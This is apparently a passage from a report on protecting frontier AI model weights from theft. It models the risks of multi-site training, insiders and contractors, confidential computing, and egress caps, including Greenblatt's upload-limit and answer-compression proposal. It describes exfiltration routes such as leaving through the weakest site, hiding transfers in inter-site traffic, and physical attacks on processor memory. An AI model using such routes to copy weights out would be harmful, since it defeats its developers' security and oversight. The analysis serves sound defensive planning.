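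The identity system is just as attractive a target for attackers. RAND describes how the SolarWinds attackers forged the tokens that prove a user's identity to Microsoft's cloud, which gave them access to the cloud resources of the organizations they had broken into. RAND's interviewees also worried about "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations or legal departments reach every encryption key in an emergency. An attacker who steals one of these people's credentials may not need to break into any site.

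To include a shared cause, let *q* be the chance that an attacker takes over a system that exposes every site. The weights are safe only if this system holds and every site holds, so

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The table uses an invented *q* of 5 percent a year.

| Arrangement | Independent sites only | With a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One site at 2% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
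| Three sites at 2%, one at 10% | 15.3% | 19.5% |
| Four sites at 2% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Three perfect sites, one at 10% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Four perfect sites | 0% | 5.0% |

The last row shows that improving site security cannot bring the risk below *q*. But the first row shows that a single campus has a control plane too. Four equal sites carry about four times the risk of one without the shared cause, but less than twice the risk with it. The number of sites matters less when a larger share of the risk comes from common systems.

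The same reasoning applies to flaws that several sites share, for example because they use identical designs. If one shared flaw accounts for the whole 2 percent risk at each of four sites, then either all four are compromised or none is, and the total risk is 2 percent rather than 8. A shared flaw can let a thief steal from several sites at once, but if the sites hold identical copies of the weights, the thief gains nothing from the copies after the first.

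The obvious remedy, giving each site its own control plane, can increase the risk of theft. Four separate systems with a 5 percent risk each would give attackers four chances and raise the total risk from 5 percent to 18.5 percent. Separation reduces the risk of theft only if each smaller system is much harder to take over, with a risk below about 1.3 percent in this example. That may well be realistic, because a control plane for one building can refuse every command from outside, while one that runs four sites has to accept commands over long distances. Separation also limits the damage from sabotage.

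Diversity helps most when an attacker has to defeat several defences in a row. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every connection between facilities, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. If each product independently had a 5 percent chance of a usable flaw, the chance that both did would be 0.25 percent. If two sites each used a single device from a different supplier, an attacker would need only one flaw to get into either site, and the chance of at least one would be almost 10 percent. RAND applies the same principle by requiring two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed.

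### Taking the weights out by the easiest exit

Stealing weights involves reaching them and then getting them out. A site may be good at preventing one step and poor at preventing the other. When private links join the sites, an intruder can reach the weights at one site, send them to another, and get them out from there.

The invented figures for the four sites can illustrate this. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of reaching the weights at each strong site and, having reached them, a 20 percent chance of getting them out, which gives the 2 percent used above. At the weak site the chances are 20 and 50 percent, which gives 10 percent. If intruders have to take the weights out through the site they entered, the total chance of theft is 15 percent, as before. If they can move the weights freely between sites, an intruder at any site can use the weak site's exit. The chance of reaching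 the weights at one or more sites is 1 − 0.90³ × 0.80, or about 42 percent, and the weak site's exit works half the time, so the chance of theft rises to about 21 percent.

Attackers could take the weights out through a site that does no training and did not hold the weights beforehand, such as an office, a test cluster or a supplier's connection, as long as the private network reaches it. The SL5 draft therefore treats remote offices on the protected network like data centres and requires every facility to meet all of the draft's requirements. RAND's cases show how attackers can spread from such places. Attackers of the Sands hotel company broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior engineer's credentials there, and used them to take over the rest of the network. The attack on the retailer Target started with a heating and air-conditioning contractor.

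Security researchers describe such routes with an attack graph, in which each point is a system and each arrow is a step an intruder could take. *Morshed* (2020), a study of how several defenders of connected systems decide where to invest, gives each arrow the probability that an attacker who controls one system can compromise the next. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that an attacker completes it. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of taking over a test server and then a 20 percent chance of reaching the weights from there, the path adds a 6 percent risk that an inspection of the training site's own doors and firewalls would miss.

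An intruder could hide such a transfer in the traffic between sites. A training run sends terabytes over these links, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may not work at the data rates of AI training. The SL5 draft forbids network links between the isolated areas that hold the weights. This would stop an intruder from moving the weights over such links, but it would also stop the sites from synchronizing as they do now.

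### The comparison with one large campus

Comparing one site at 2 percent with four sites at 2 percent each overstates the added risk of multi-site training, because a campus that does the work of four sites is harder to protect than one small site. It needs about as many machines as the four sites combined, and probably several buildings and almost as many people.

Part of the risk grows with the amount of equipment and staff, wherever they are. Another part comes with each new location, through things like its perimeter, local contractors and network connections. If four sites each have a 2 percent risk, their total risk is about 8 percent. A single campus with the same computing power would also have a risk of about 8 percent if all of the risk depended on size, about 5 percent if half of it did, and 2 percent if none of it did. The campus is no worse in any of these cases, but its advantage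 ranges from nothing to a factor of four.

Training at a single site does not remove the weakest-link problem either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that even the most advanced deployments that use confidential computing (the protected processing described earlier) depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. With 40 such components, each carrying a risk of only 0.1 percent, the formula gives a risk of almost 4 percent for one well-protected deployment.

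The word "site" is also ambiguous. Meta's Prometheus cluster spans several buildings across a region, and a developer could call it one site or many. RAND avoids the problem at SL4 by requiring that the weights stay in protected setups with tightly controlled connections to the outside. A setup may be a single device or a whole data centre, and a developer may have several, each with its own copy. Security depends on how many such boundaries a thief could try, how strong they are, and how much equipment and how many people are inside each one. A campus with one fence around 100,000 machines could be less secure than four sites that each keep everything worth stealing in a small locked area.

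Distance between sites does give defenders one opportunity. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the fast networks inside training clusters lack the points where security teams would normally inspect and block traffic. Between distant sites, however, all the traffic has to pass through a few fibre links, which are natural places to inspect and block it. This is useful only if defenders can tell a stolen checkpoint from a gradient.

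Proposals to limit where weights are kept still allow more than one site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests restricting a model's weights to a small number of locations, perhaps the data centre that trained it and a few others, so that outsiders could monitor every use of the model.

### Would one owner let a site fall behind?

The weakest-site argument is much less persuasive if all the sites are equally secure. In the example, bringing the fourth site up to the standard of the others halves the risk, leaving only the ordinary risk of having four locations. A developer that controls all its sites can require equal protection, but whether it will depends partly on economics.

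In Varian's model, several people each decide how much effort to put into a shared system. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by working harder than the least careful member, so reliability depends on whoever has the least to gain relative to the cost of effort. As the group grows, it becomes more likely to include someone with a very high cost of effort, and reliability falls. If all the members have the same costs and benefits, the size of the group doesn't affect reliability.

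A developer with several sites of its own resembles this last case, except that a new site adds costs without adding a stake in the system, because it holds the same weights as the others. A new member of Varian's group adds both. If the weights are worth *V* to the owner, each unit of effort costs *c* at each of *n* sites, and *S*(*x*) is the chance that the weights stay safe when every site makes effort *x*, the owner wants to maximize *V* × *S*(*x*) − *ncx*. The best level of effort is where *S*′(*x*) = *nc*/*V*, the point at which the value of a little more safety equals its cost across all *n* sites. This level falls as the number of sites grows.

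Suppose *S*(*x*) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so that each unit of effort cuts the risk to a bit over a third of what it was, and suppose *V* is 100 times *c*. With one site, the owner should buy 4.6 units and accept a 1 percent risk. With four sites, the owner should buy 3.2 units for each, about 12.9 in all, and accept a 4 percent risk. The owner then spends almost three times as much and is four times as likely to lose the weights, even though all the sites are equally strong and attackers strike only one of them. An owner who can spread the cost of one design or one monitoring team over all the sites would do better than this toy model suggests. But the model shows that protecting every site equally doesn't by itself make four sites as secure as one.

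Varian also considers an attacker who responds to the defender's effort. If protecting the system is cheap relative to its value to the defender, and attacking it is expensive relative to the prize, the attacker gives up. In the opposite case, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacker keeps attacking. Additional sites favour the attacker, because the defender has to pay for effort at every site, while the attacker needs to steal a copy from only one. A defender whose ratio of cost to value is a third of the attacker's could deter the attacker with one site but not with four.

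When the sites have separate owners, the problem is closer to Varian's original one. If the weights are stolen from a landlord or cloud provider, it loses a customer and some reputation, while the developer loses the model. The landlord therefore has less incentive to spend on security, and under the weakest-link rule its choice determines how secure the whole run is. Varian shows that making one party pay for every failure does not generally solve this. Courts need a negligence rule, which sets a required level of care and makes only those who fall short of it pay. The equivalent in a contract between a developer and its landlords is an agreed minimum level of security that someone checks.

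Some evidence suggests that separate owners may do better than this. Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule, since anyone who slacks off lowers the result for everybody, including themselves. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. The participants took turns, however, whereas a landlord in one state cannot easily see how carefully a landlord in another checks badges. By contrast, *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) found that defenders with separate, unrelated targets tend to protect them too much, presumably because a well-guarded target sends the attacker to someone else's. Sites that hold the same weights don't benefit in this way from diverting a thief to one another.

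The least secure copy of the weights may be on a serving machine rather than at a training site. *CloakLM* (2026), which presents a way to hide weights in the memory of serving machines, notes that training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters with tightly controlled configurations, while serving often relies on rented chips and shared data centres. A developer that tests an unreleased model on rented machines could therefore lose the weights from a location it did not consider part of the run, even if its training sites are well secured.

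### More chances to notice, and more to destroy

Several sites could also help the defender, because an attacker who fails at one may raise the alarm at all of them. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, a 30 percent chance of detection, and a 60 percent chance that the attacker leaves unnoticed and tries the next site. If alarms had no effect, an attacker who tried four sites in turn would succeed about 34 percent of the time. If the first alarm led the developer to lock down every site, the figure would be 22 percent, still more than twice the 10 percent chance at a single site. With lockdown, the attacker's chance would never exceed 25 percent however many sites there were, so quick detection limits how much risk additional sites add.

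The benefit depends on detecting the intruder before the weights have left. RAND reports that the most skilled groups often stay undetected for years. A developer can improve its chances of detection with honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open. Many of RAND's experts, however, considered them ineffective. One campus can hold as many decoys as four sites, so honeypots are not a reason to split a run across sites.

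Using several sites makes a model easier to steal but harder to destroy, so the case for it is strongest when the attacker wants to destroy the model. RAND's 2024 report deals only with theft. The SL5 draft also covers sabotage, since a hostile state that cannot steal a capability may want to stop a rival from acquiring it. If each site had a 2 percent yearly risk of a disaster that destroyed its copy, a run at one site would face that full risk, while four sites with independent risks would lose every copy in the same year about once in six million years. The model's survival depends on the best-protected copy, as with Varian's several walls.

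Other kinds of sabotage get easier with more sites. Cutting one link can halt a run that synchronizes at every step, at least until the developer restarts it without the missing site. Corrupting the updates is worse, and it makes the weakest site matter as much for the model's integrity as for its secrecy. Every site applies the same averaged gradient, so an attacker who can alter the updates at one site can alter the model at all of them. Unless somebody notices, the damage also carries into every later checkpoint.

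A developer that mainly fears losing the model can protect it without adding training sites by storing an encrypted checkpoint far from the campus and keeping the decryption key somewhere else. This adds one copy of the weights, which a thief cannot read without the key, and no machines that need decrypted weights to run. The backup does not replace lost computing power, so an attack on the only campus could still stop the run for months.

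## Who gains access when a site is added?

A new training site gives very few extra people permission to read the weights, but it gives many more people physical access to the machines that hold them. Engineers can run a distant site from their existing offices, but people on site still have to guard and clean the building, maintain the cooling and replace broken servers. Many of these people work for other companies.

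### Permission, control and presence

People can have three kinds of access to weights. Read permission lets someone open the files through the developer's access system, as a researcher studying the model's internals might. Administrative control lets someone control the machines, for example by changing their firmware or choosing which programs they run. Physical presence means being able to stand next to a server, perhaps without any account on it.

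Attackers can turn one kind of access into another. An administrator with no permission to open the weights may still be able to read them from a machine's memory, or change where the training job saves its checkpoints. RAND warns that physical access usually leads to useful access, even to encrypted data, because an intruder can leave something behind that waits for a legitimate user to log in. When RAND wrote, a USB stick that types its own commands cost about $80, and a cable with a hidden, remotely controlled chip cost $180. In one public collection of more than 20,000 American data breaches, almost 12 percent involved something physical, though the collection may define "physical" more broadly than RAND does.

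A device plugged into one training server reaches only part of the model, a quarter of it in the earlier AWS example. The greater danger is that the thief can use the device to get into the management network, and from there into the machines that hold the rest.

RAND's SL3 benchmark lets at most 20 people copy the weights, at most 100 run their own code on them through an interface that restricts output, and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. These limits apply only to people with permission, so they exclude workers such as a technician who replaces a power supply. RAND covers those workers separately with rules on locks, guards and inspections.

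### The people who come with a building

A developer can own a site, rent space in someone else's building (colocation), or rent both space and machines from a cloud provider. The table shows who typically has what access in each case.

| Group | What they can usually reach | What a new site adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's researchers and engineers | Weights, if authorized; control of the training software | Few people, if the same team runs every site |
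| Cloud provider's administrators | The software underneath the developer's own | Another company with control, if the developer rents the machines |
| Site technicians | Servers, drives and cables, by hand | A new crew |
| Hardware vendors | Firmware from a distance; the machines during repairs | More visits, and possibly new suppliers |
| Network carriers | The fibre and the equipment along it | A new route that carries training traffic |
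| Guards | Doors, keys and cameras | A new crew, often from a contractor |
| Cleaners and building contractors | Rooms, and sometimes cooling and power controls | New firms, often local |
| Construction crews | Walls, ducts and wiring before the machines arrive | A large temporary workforce |

Most of these people would also work at a single large campus. The exception is the staff of the carrier that connects the training sites. Encryption should prevent them from reading the traffic, but they can still see how much passes and when, and they can cut the line.

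Technicians have the most routine reason to handle the machines. In AWS's example, 0.1 percent of machines fail each day. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would have about 12 failures a day. Some need only a restart, but others require someone to open the server or remove it. Dividing the same GPUs among four sites doesn't change the number of repairs, but it splits them among four crews, each with its own recruitment and supervisors.

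A cleaner needs no technical skill to plant a device that someone else supplies. RAND reports that attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank's London office in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme reportedly used several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device. Both operations targeted well-guarded sites and relied on an ordinary reason for being inside.

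Construction crews normally leave before any weights arrive, so they have less opportunity to steal them, but they could still hide devices in the building. RAND lists electrical wiring in the walls among the things a supply-chain attacker could tamper with. When a developer expands a site in phases, builders also work close to halls where a model is already being trained.

RAND's physical security rules get much stricter at the higher levels. At SL3, every path from a public area to the machines must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and guards should work for the developer or a high-end security firm, not for the building's owner. RAND suggests hourly searches for intruders and monthly searches for unauthorized devices. At SL4, even two people together cannot reach the protected machines without further approval, and third parties may not have any access. RAND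 doubts that standard cloud services could meet the SL4 rules on storing weights. Such services would need at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

### Two break-ins through a supplier

A hacking group that RAND describes as based in China took tens of millions of background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management, using a credential it had stolen from a subcontractor. The records included forms on which applicants for security clearances describe their lives in detail. These forms would help an intelligence service find people it could bribe or pressure, including some who now work at data centres.

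The second case is the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, which exposed financial information on 110 million customers. The attackers got in through the heating and air conditioning system. RAND says security experts consider such low-tech building systems full of similar weaknesses.

A supplier's access can therefore matter even when its work has nothing to do with the data a thief wants. Training sites need a lot of cooling, and the firms that maintain it may want remote connections to monitor pumps and chillers. A developer with four sites might hire four local firms, which gives attackers four suppliers to try. It might instead hire one national firm whose login works everywhere, which creates a shared cause like those described in the previous section. The best protection is a building-control network with no route to the training machines, so that the supplier's security matters less.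 At SL3, RAND also asks suppliers to match the developer's own security if their staff, code or services could reach sensitive material. A cloud company might manage that, but a local air-conditioning firm probably could not.

The comparison is limited because personal records are useful a few at a time, while a thief who wants a working model has to move hundreds of gigabytes. Both breaches also began over a network, so they provide evidence about suppliers with remote access but little about how often cleaners or guards help a thief.

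### Should only a few dozen people be able to read the weights?

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorized access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless developers cut the number aggressively, for example "to the low tens". Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

The number of authorized people matters because each one adds some risk. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else use their account. This rate is invented, and the calculation treats people as independent. With 30 people, the chance of at least one such event is about 0.3 percent a year. With 300 people it is about 3 percent, and with 3,000 it is about 26 percent.

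A small group is also easier to watch. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or sensitive systems. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Loyalty is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a spy can pretend to be anyone. For example, a spy may pose as a campaigner for openness to approach an employee who thinks the company is too secretive.

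The argument against a drastic cut in access is that it would harm research. RAND acknowledges that popular software for finding errors and studying how models work gives its users the full weights, so limiting access to 30 people would prevent many researchers from using their ordinary tools. The experts disagreed most about measures like this, which do great harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

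RAND proposes limiting what people with access can do. A researcher could send an input through the model, receive the output of its last layer, and send gradients back without seeing any weights. The security team has to check such an interface carefully, since a function that returns one weight at a time may look harmless but would reveal the whole model if run often enough. In the calculation above, an interface that stopped nine out of ten attempts to steal the weights would make 300 users about as risky as 30 people with direct access.

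Asking a second person to approve each request has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which employees get temporary access to the weights by using a physical security key, giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval at the time. If the colleague wrongly approved one bad request in ten, the risk would again fall by a factor of ten. The gain would be smaller if people approved requests out of habit.

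None of these numbers has to rise when the developer adds a site, because the same researchers can use every site. But strict rules on physical presence do require more trusted people. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lets only people with its highest vetting grade enter protected areas unescorted, and it requires two authorized people to be present at all times. Covering two posts around the clock takes 336 hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees' work. Four sites would need about 34 employees, not counting cover for holidays and sickness, even if each had only one protected area.

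That is already more than "the low tens", before counting any researchers. The draft gives the same top grade to people who look after the weights and people who may enter protected areas without an escort, but a developer could separate the two roles. Someone who escorts a repair crew does not need an account that can open the weights. A limit of a few dozen people is reasonable for permission to read the weights, but not for everyone who works near the machines.

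### Are a data-centre partner's employees insiders?

A public dispute about Anthropic also centred on the difference between permission and presence. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on its own scale that is unrelated to RAND's numbering. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic counted criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees among these attackers. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those with persistent access, or the ability to request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights".

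A critic argued that because customers can use Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, copies of the weights must run in those companies' data centres. If a senior executive at one of them ordered it, the critic said, employees could reach the machines, alter the access logs and extract the weights. Anthropic had promised in its security standard to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams, so the critic concluded that it was breaking its own policy. The critic thought such a theft unlikely and did not claim that anyone had tried it.

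A senior member of the company's security staff replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment, including partners' clouds, and has made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships. A second employee argued that the standard did not cover theft ordered by a partner's executives, and read "insider" as including people at other companies who have authorized access. The critic estimated that this reading could place 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the standard, when readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. The employee answered that far fewer than thousands of people at the partners had authorized access. The employee considered people there who had physical access to the machines but no authorization to be attackers covered by the standard, and thought the company was well protected against them. The employee gave this as a personal impression,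 without knowing every detail of how the company had checked its partners, and promised to push for clearer wording.

The policy text supports the critic's view of who counts as an insider. It ties its definition to "internal employees", which most readers would take to mean the company's own staff, and covers partners in a separate clause. That clause requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the same criteria in a partner's environment, even if the partner has different safeguards, so partners' staff have no general exemption.

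The public documents are not enough to establish whether the protection works. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including two-step login, code review by several people, audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access. Most of these restrict accounts and software. The report's discussion of physical attacks covers break-ins at offices and pressure on employees, but not someone opening a server in a partner's data center.

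A defender of the cloud companies replied that being near a server is not the same as having access to its data. Amazon says its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its cloud servers, gives none of its employees a way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap that would undermine this claim. This is a strong answer to the worry about administrators, but a weaker one to the critic's case of a skilled team with physical possession of the machine and unlimited time.

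The dispute concerned copies that serve customers, but a developer that trains in a rented building also has to worry that its landlord may be a rival. A company that trains its own models in data centres it owns avoids this problem, though it still depends on contractors.

### Keeping the operator out with confidential computing

Confidential computing is the main technical protection against an operator whom the developer does not fully trust. Encryption protects weights on disks and cables, but ordinary processors have to decrypt them before calculating with them, and whoever controls the machine's operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the processor. The attestation described earlier includes a digital fingerprint of the code running there. The developer's key server, at another location,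 sends the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and the fingerprint matches approved code. That code encrypts anything sensitive before it leaves the protected area.

The operator can still switch the machine off, but should see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this approach was the next strategic step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND also specifies that the encryption key must originate in the protected area and never leave it, and that the approved code must have no way of outputting the weights.

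That last condition suits serving better than training, because training must save the whole model in checkpoints. The developer can encrypt those files with a key that the operator lacks, but a flaw in the code that saves them could still expose the model. Each change to the training code also produces a new fingerprint that someone has to approve.

Current accelerators provide only part of this protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reports that in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the features that isolate memory and verify code depend on the protected area of the server's main processor. An attacker who defeats that processor's protection could therefore undermine the accelerator's too. The draft standard cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and need not trust the main processor. It also warns that an attacker could combine individually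 permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data, and that current products have no defence against this. One remedy is to allow only a fixed set of programs that engineers have checked both separately and together, though this makes the software more complicated.

Commercial makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. They designed these features mainly against malicious software, other customers on the same hardware and administrators working at a keyboard. To stop someone who attaches equipment to the wires between a processor and its memory, the chip would have to encrypt everything it stores there, detect any alteration, and notice if someone replaced new data with an older copy. These protections take up memory and slow down chips that buyers choose for speed. Makers therefore assume that whoever runs the building will prevent physical attacks. A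 developer renting space must rely on the operator to do this, even though the technology was supposed to protect the developer from that operator.

In 2025, several academic teams showed how much depends on this assumption by breaking the protection on both Intel and AMD chips with small, inexpensive devices placed between server processors and their memory. In some cases they recovered the secret keys that sign attestations, which is the gap in OPAQUE's standard noted earlier. The chip makers responded that they had not promised protection against physical attacks.

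These attacks need an open server, special equipment, skill and time, so a cleaner could not carry one out in passing. A repair technician could do so more easily, because opening servers is part of the job. Confidential computing could therefore remove most of the danger from an operator's remote administrators but leave much of the danger from people in the building. Chips and enclosures that detect tampering would reduce the remaining danger. The SL5 draft calls for both, but notes that security features take years to develop and that developers must raise them with chip makers during the design phase. Until such hardware is available, sites will have to rely on locks, escorts and inspections to stop the attacks that their chips do not.

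## How does an egress cap protect weights at a single site?

An egress cap limits how much data can leave a site in a given time. If locks, vetting and confidential computing fail and an intruder reaches the weights, the cap makes it slow to get them out.

An egress cap works because weights are unusually large for a secret. No practical limit on traffic would stop someone from sending out a batch of private emails, which takes seconds. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and the site that holds it may have little else to send out. A data-centre connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer a 1-terabyte model in 80 seconds. A cap of 200 gigabytes a day, roughly the speed of a modest home broadband line, would stretch that to five days.

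### How long would a theft take?

The time a thief needs depends on three quantities:

time to steal = size of the weights / (cap × share of the cap a thief can use unnoticed)

A thief who doesn't mind setting off alarms can use the whole cap, so the theft takes 1,000 / 200 = 5 days. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to leave room for the site's normal traffic and avoid a suspicious rise in the total. If that leaves the thief a tenth of the cap, the theft takes 1,000 / (200 × 0.1) = 50 days.

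The formula should use the size of the smallest version of the weights worth stealing. Published work shows that weights compress well, so a cap needs a margin, such as the tenfold margin RAND (2024) advised.

| Share of a 200 GB daily cap that the thief uses | All 1 TB | A tenth of the size, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 days | 12 hours |
| A tenth | 50 days | 5 days |
| A hundredth | 500 days | 50 days |

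RAND's margin cancels out the thief's need for stealth, which brings the 50 days back down to 5.

A security team can also work out the cap from the time it needs to find an intruder. Suppose the team wants 30 days, assumes that a thief needs to take only 100 gigabytes, and thinks the thief could use half the cap unnoticed. The cap should then be at most 100 / (30 × 0.5), or about 6.7 gigabytes a day, which is one-thirtieth of the cap above.

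If an egress cap keeps total outbound traffic below 100 gigabytes over the model's useful life, even a thief who controls every machine at the site cannot send out a working copy of the weights. For a useful life of two years, that means a cap of about 137 megabytes a day.

### From a proposal to a control in use

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, set out the idea in detail in a 2024 post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, though he did not claim to have invented it. He argued that an upload limit is simpler to enforce than most security measures, so it might hold even after an intruder had taken over every server that runs the model. He estimated a chance of about 25 percent that this could cheaply force thieves to break into the building. He also saw a 60 percent chance that limiting uploads and compressing the model's answers would be a useful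 defence even without strong guarantees. These odds are informed guesses, as Greenblatt said that he was not a security expert and that no specialist had reviewed the post.

RAND's benchmarks include output limits at two levels. At SL3, the limits apply to one form of researcher access, in which researchers may run any code in an environment that releases, for example, less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. RAND describes a server with two connections, one that only takes in code and data and one that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, extracting 1 terabyte would take about 285 years.

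RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. This is a good defence against one dishonest researcher, who would need 83 years to take 1 terabyte. It is weak against an intruder who has broken into the account system, because 50 accounts could release 600 gigabytes a year, far above RAND's 1 percent. If a tenth of the terabyte were enough, the intruder would need only two months.

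At SL4, the limit covers every connection between the protected machines and the outside world, and hardware has to enforce it, for instance with cables that cannot carry more data. RAND gives the example of a yearly total equal to 5 percent of the weights' size. For a 1-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or 137 megabytes a day, as in the calculation above. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to copy the weights, or two years if a tenth as much data were enough. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. The draft SL5 standard also relies on limits set in hardware.

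Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" egress controls around the environments that hold its weights, and called them experimental. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to learn how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect attacks. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make stealing the weights unnoticed very difficult, even for an intruder who had broken into much of the rest of its systems. It also saw the controls as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which might eventually be necessary.

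In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable measures. It claimed only that they make theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It gave no figure for the cap, so outsiders cannot put one into the formula. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next risk report, reports that egress limits are still among the ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so the public cannot tell whether the company knows of a weakness in its egress limits.

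The August report also gives reasons theft may become harder to prevent. Anthropic adds computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity, and as it closes other ways of extracting a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

Anthropic has also changed how it commits to such controls. In February, it explained that earlier editions of its safety policy had required specific controls, an approach it had found too rigid. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has separate chapters on risk reports and on a safety roadmap. A risk report describes what the company is doing at the time, so it gives outsiders less assurance than a fixed requirement would.

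### What does a site need to send out?

A cap has to leave room for everything the site legitimately sends, so it can be tight only if that traffic is small.

A site that trains a model on its own can meet this condition. It takes in huge amounts of text but sends out mainly logs, measurements and test results, as long as no other site needs its gradients. The developer has to keep checkpoint storage inside the capped area, because a complete checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up 10 terabytes and would need 50 days to leave under a cap of 200 gigabytes a day. If the developer wants to serve the finished model elsewhere, Redwood Research suggests that it could be carried there on physical storage under guard, so that the cap can stay in place.

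A site that serves customers sends out far more data, but Greenblatt expected the answers to be small enough for a cap to work, at least for a developer's best model. He based this on the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 finding that a given training budget produces the best model with about one weight for every 20 tokens of training text. If a model processed vastly more text for customers than it had read in training, the developer would probably do better to spend more on training. He therefore expected a model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens for customers as in training, and possibly far fewer.

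Over its lifetime, a model might handle anywhere from 20 tokens per weight, if it processes as much text in use as in training, to 2,000, if it processes a hundred times as much. Most of these tokens are questions and documents that customers send in, which don't have to leave the site. Suppose that a tenth are answers and that each answer token takes up four bytes as ordinary text. The answers then come to between 8 and 800 bytes per weight, compared with two bytes for the weight itself. Without compression, even the low end would require a cap that allows four times the model's size over its lifetime.

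An egress cap protects smaller models less, because they have fewer weights to steal and generate more text per weight. Developers often train a model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5 Turbo as a probable example.

Much of what a model writes can stay inside the site. Many models reason at length before answering, and the customer usually needs only the answer. If the system drafts several answers and picks the best, the rejected drafts can stay inside too. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on adjacent servers under a separate cap.

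### Compressing the answers

The developer can lower the cap further by compressing the data that leaves. Greenblatt's scheme uses two data centres and a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The strong model exists only in the inner centre. The developer trains the weak model to imitate the strong one and keeps a copy of it in both centres.

The outer centre passes each customer's question to the inner centre. The strong model writes the answer, and the inner centre sends out only the information the weak model needs to reproduce it. The outer centre rebuilds the full text with its own copy of the weak model and sends it to the customer.

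The method behind this is arithmetic coding, which uses few bits for predictable text and many for surprising text. If the weak model gave a probability *p* to the token that the strong model produced, encoding that token takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits. That is 0.15 bits at a probability of 90 percent, 1 bit at 50 percent, and 6.6 bits at 1 percent. The developer could also train the strong model to produce text that the weak one can predict more easily, though this would somewhat reduce quality.

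Fabien Roger ran a small test of the idea for Redwood Research. He trained a larger model on a public set of questions and answers, trained a smaller one to imitate its output, and measured how well the smaller one predicted new answers. The answers could be encoded in less than one bit per token, compared with about 32 bits for ordinary text. The test used Pythia models, which are fairly weak research models, and the larger model always chose its likeliest next word, which makes its text easier to predict. Compression improved as both models grew, but reaching 0.1 bits, the figure Greenblatt hoped for, seemed unlikely without further measures.

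The effect on the cap depends on how much text the model generates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Greenblatt assumed that a tenth of this came from GPT-4, or about 4 trillion tokens a year, and that GPT-4's weights would take up 1 terabyte. The table gives the smallest cap that would allow this traffic.

| How the answers leave | Bits per token | Cap needed per year | Time to steal 1 TB with the whole cap |
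|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 32 | 16 TB | 23 days |
| Compressed about as well as in Roger's test | 1 | 500 GB | 2 years |
| Compressed as well as Greenblatt hoped | 0.1 | 50 GB | 20 years |

The last row matches RAND's SL4 example of 5 percent a year. A public service of this size could therefore meet RAND's limit only with the most optimistic compression, and today's traffic is probably much heavier.

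Greenblatt also made a forecast for GPT-6, imagining weights of 100 terabytes and a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on earth. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, they would take up as much space as the weights.

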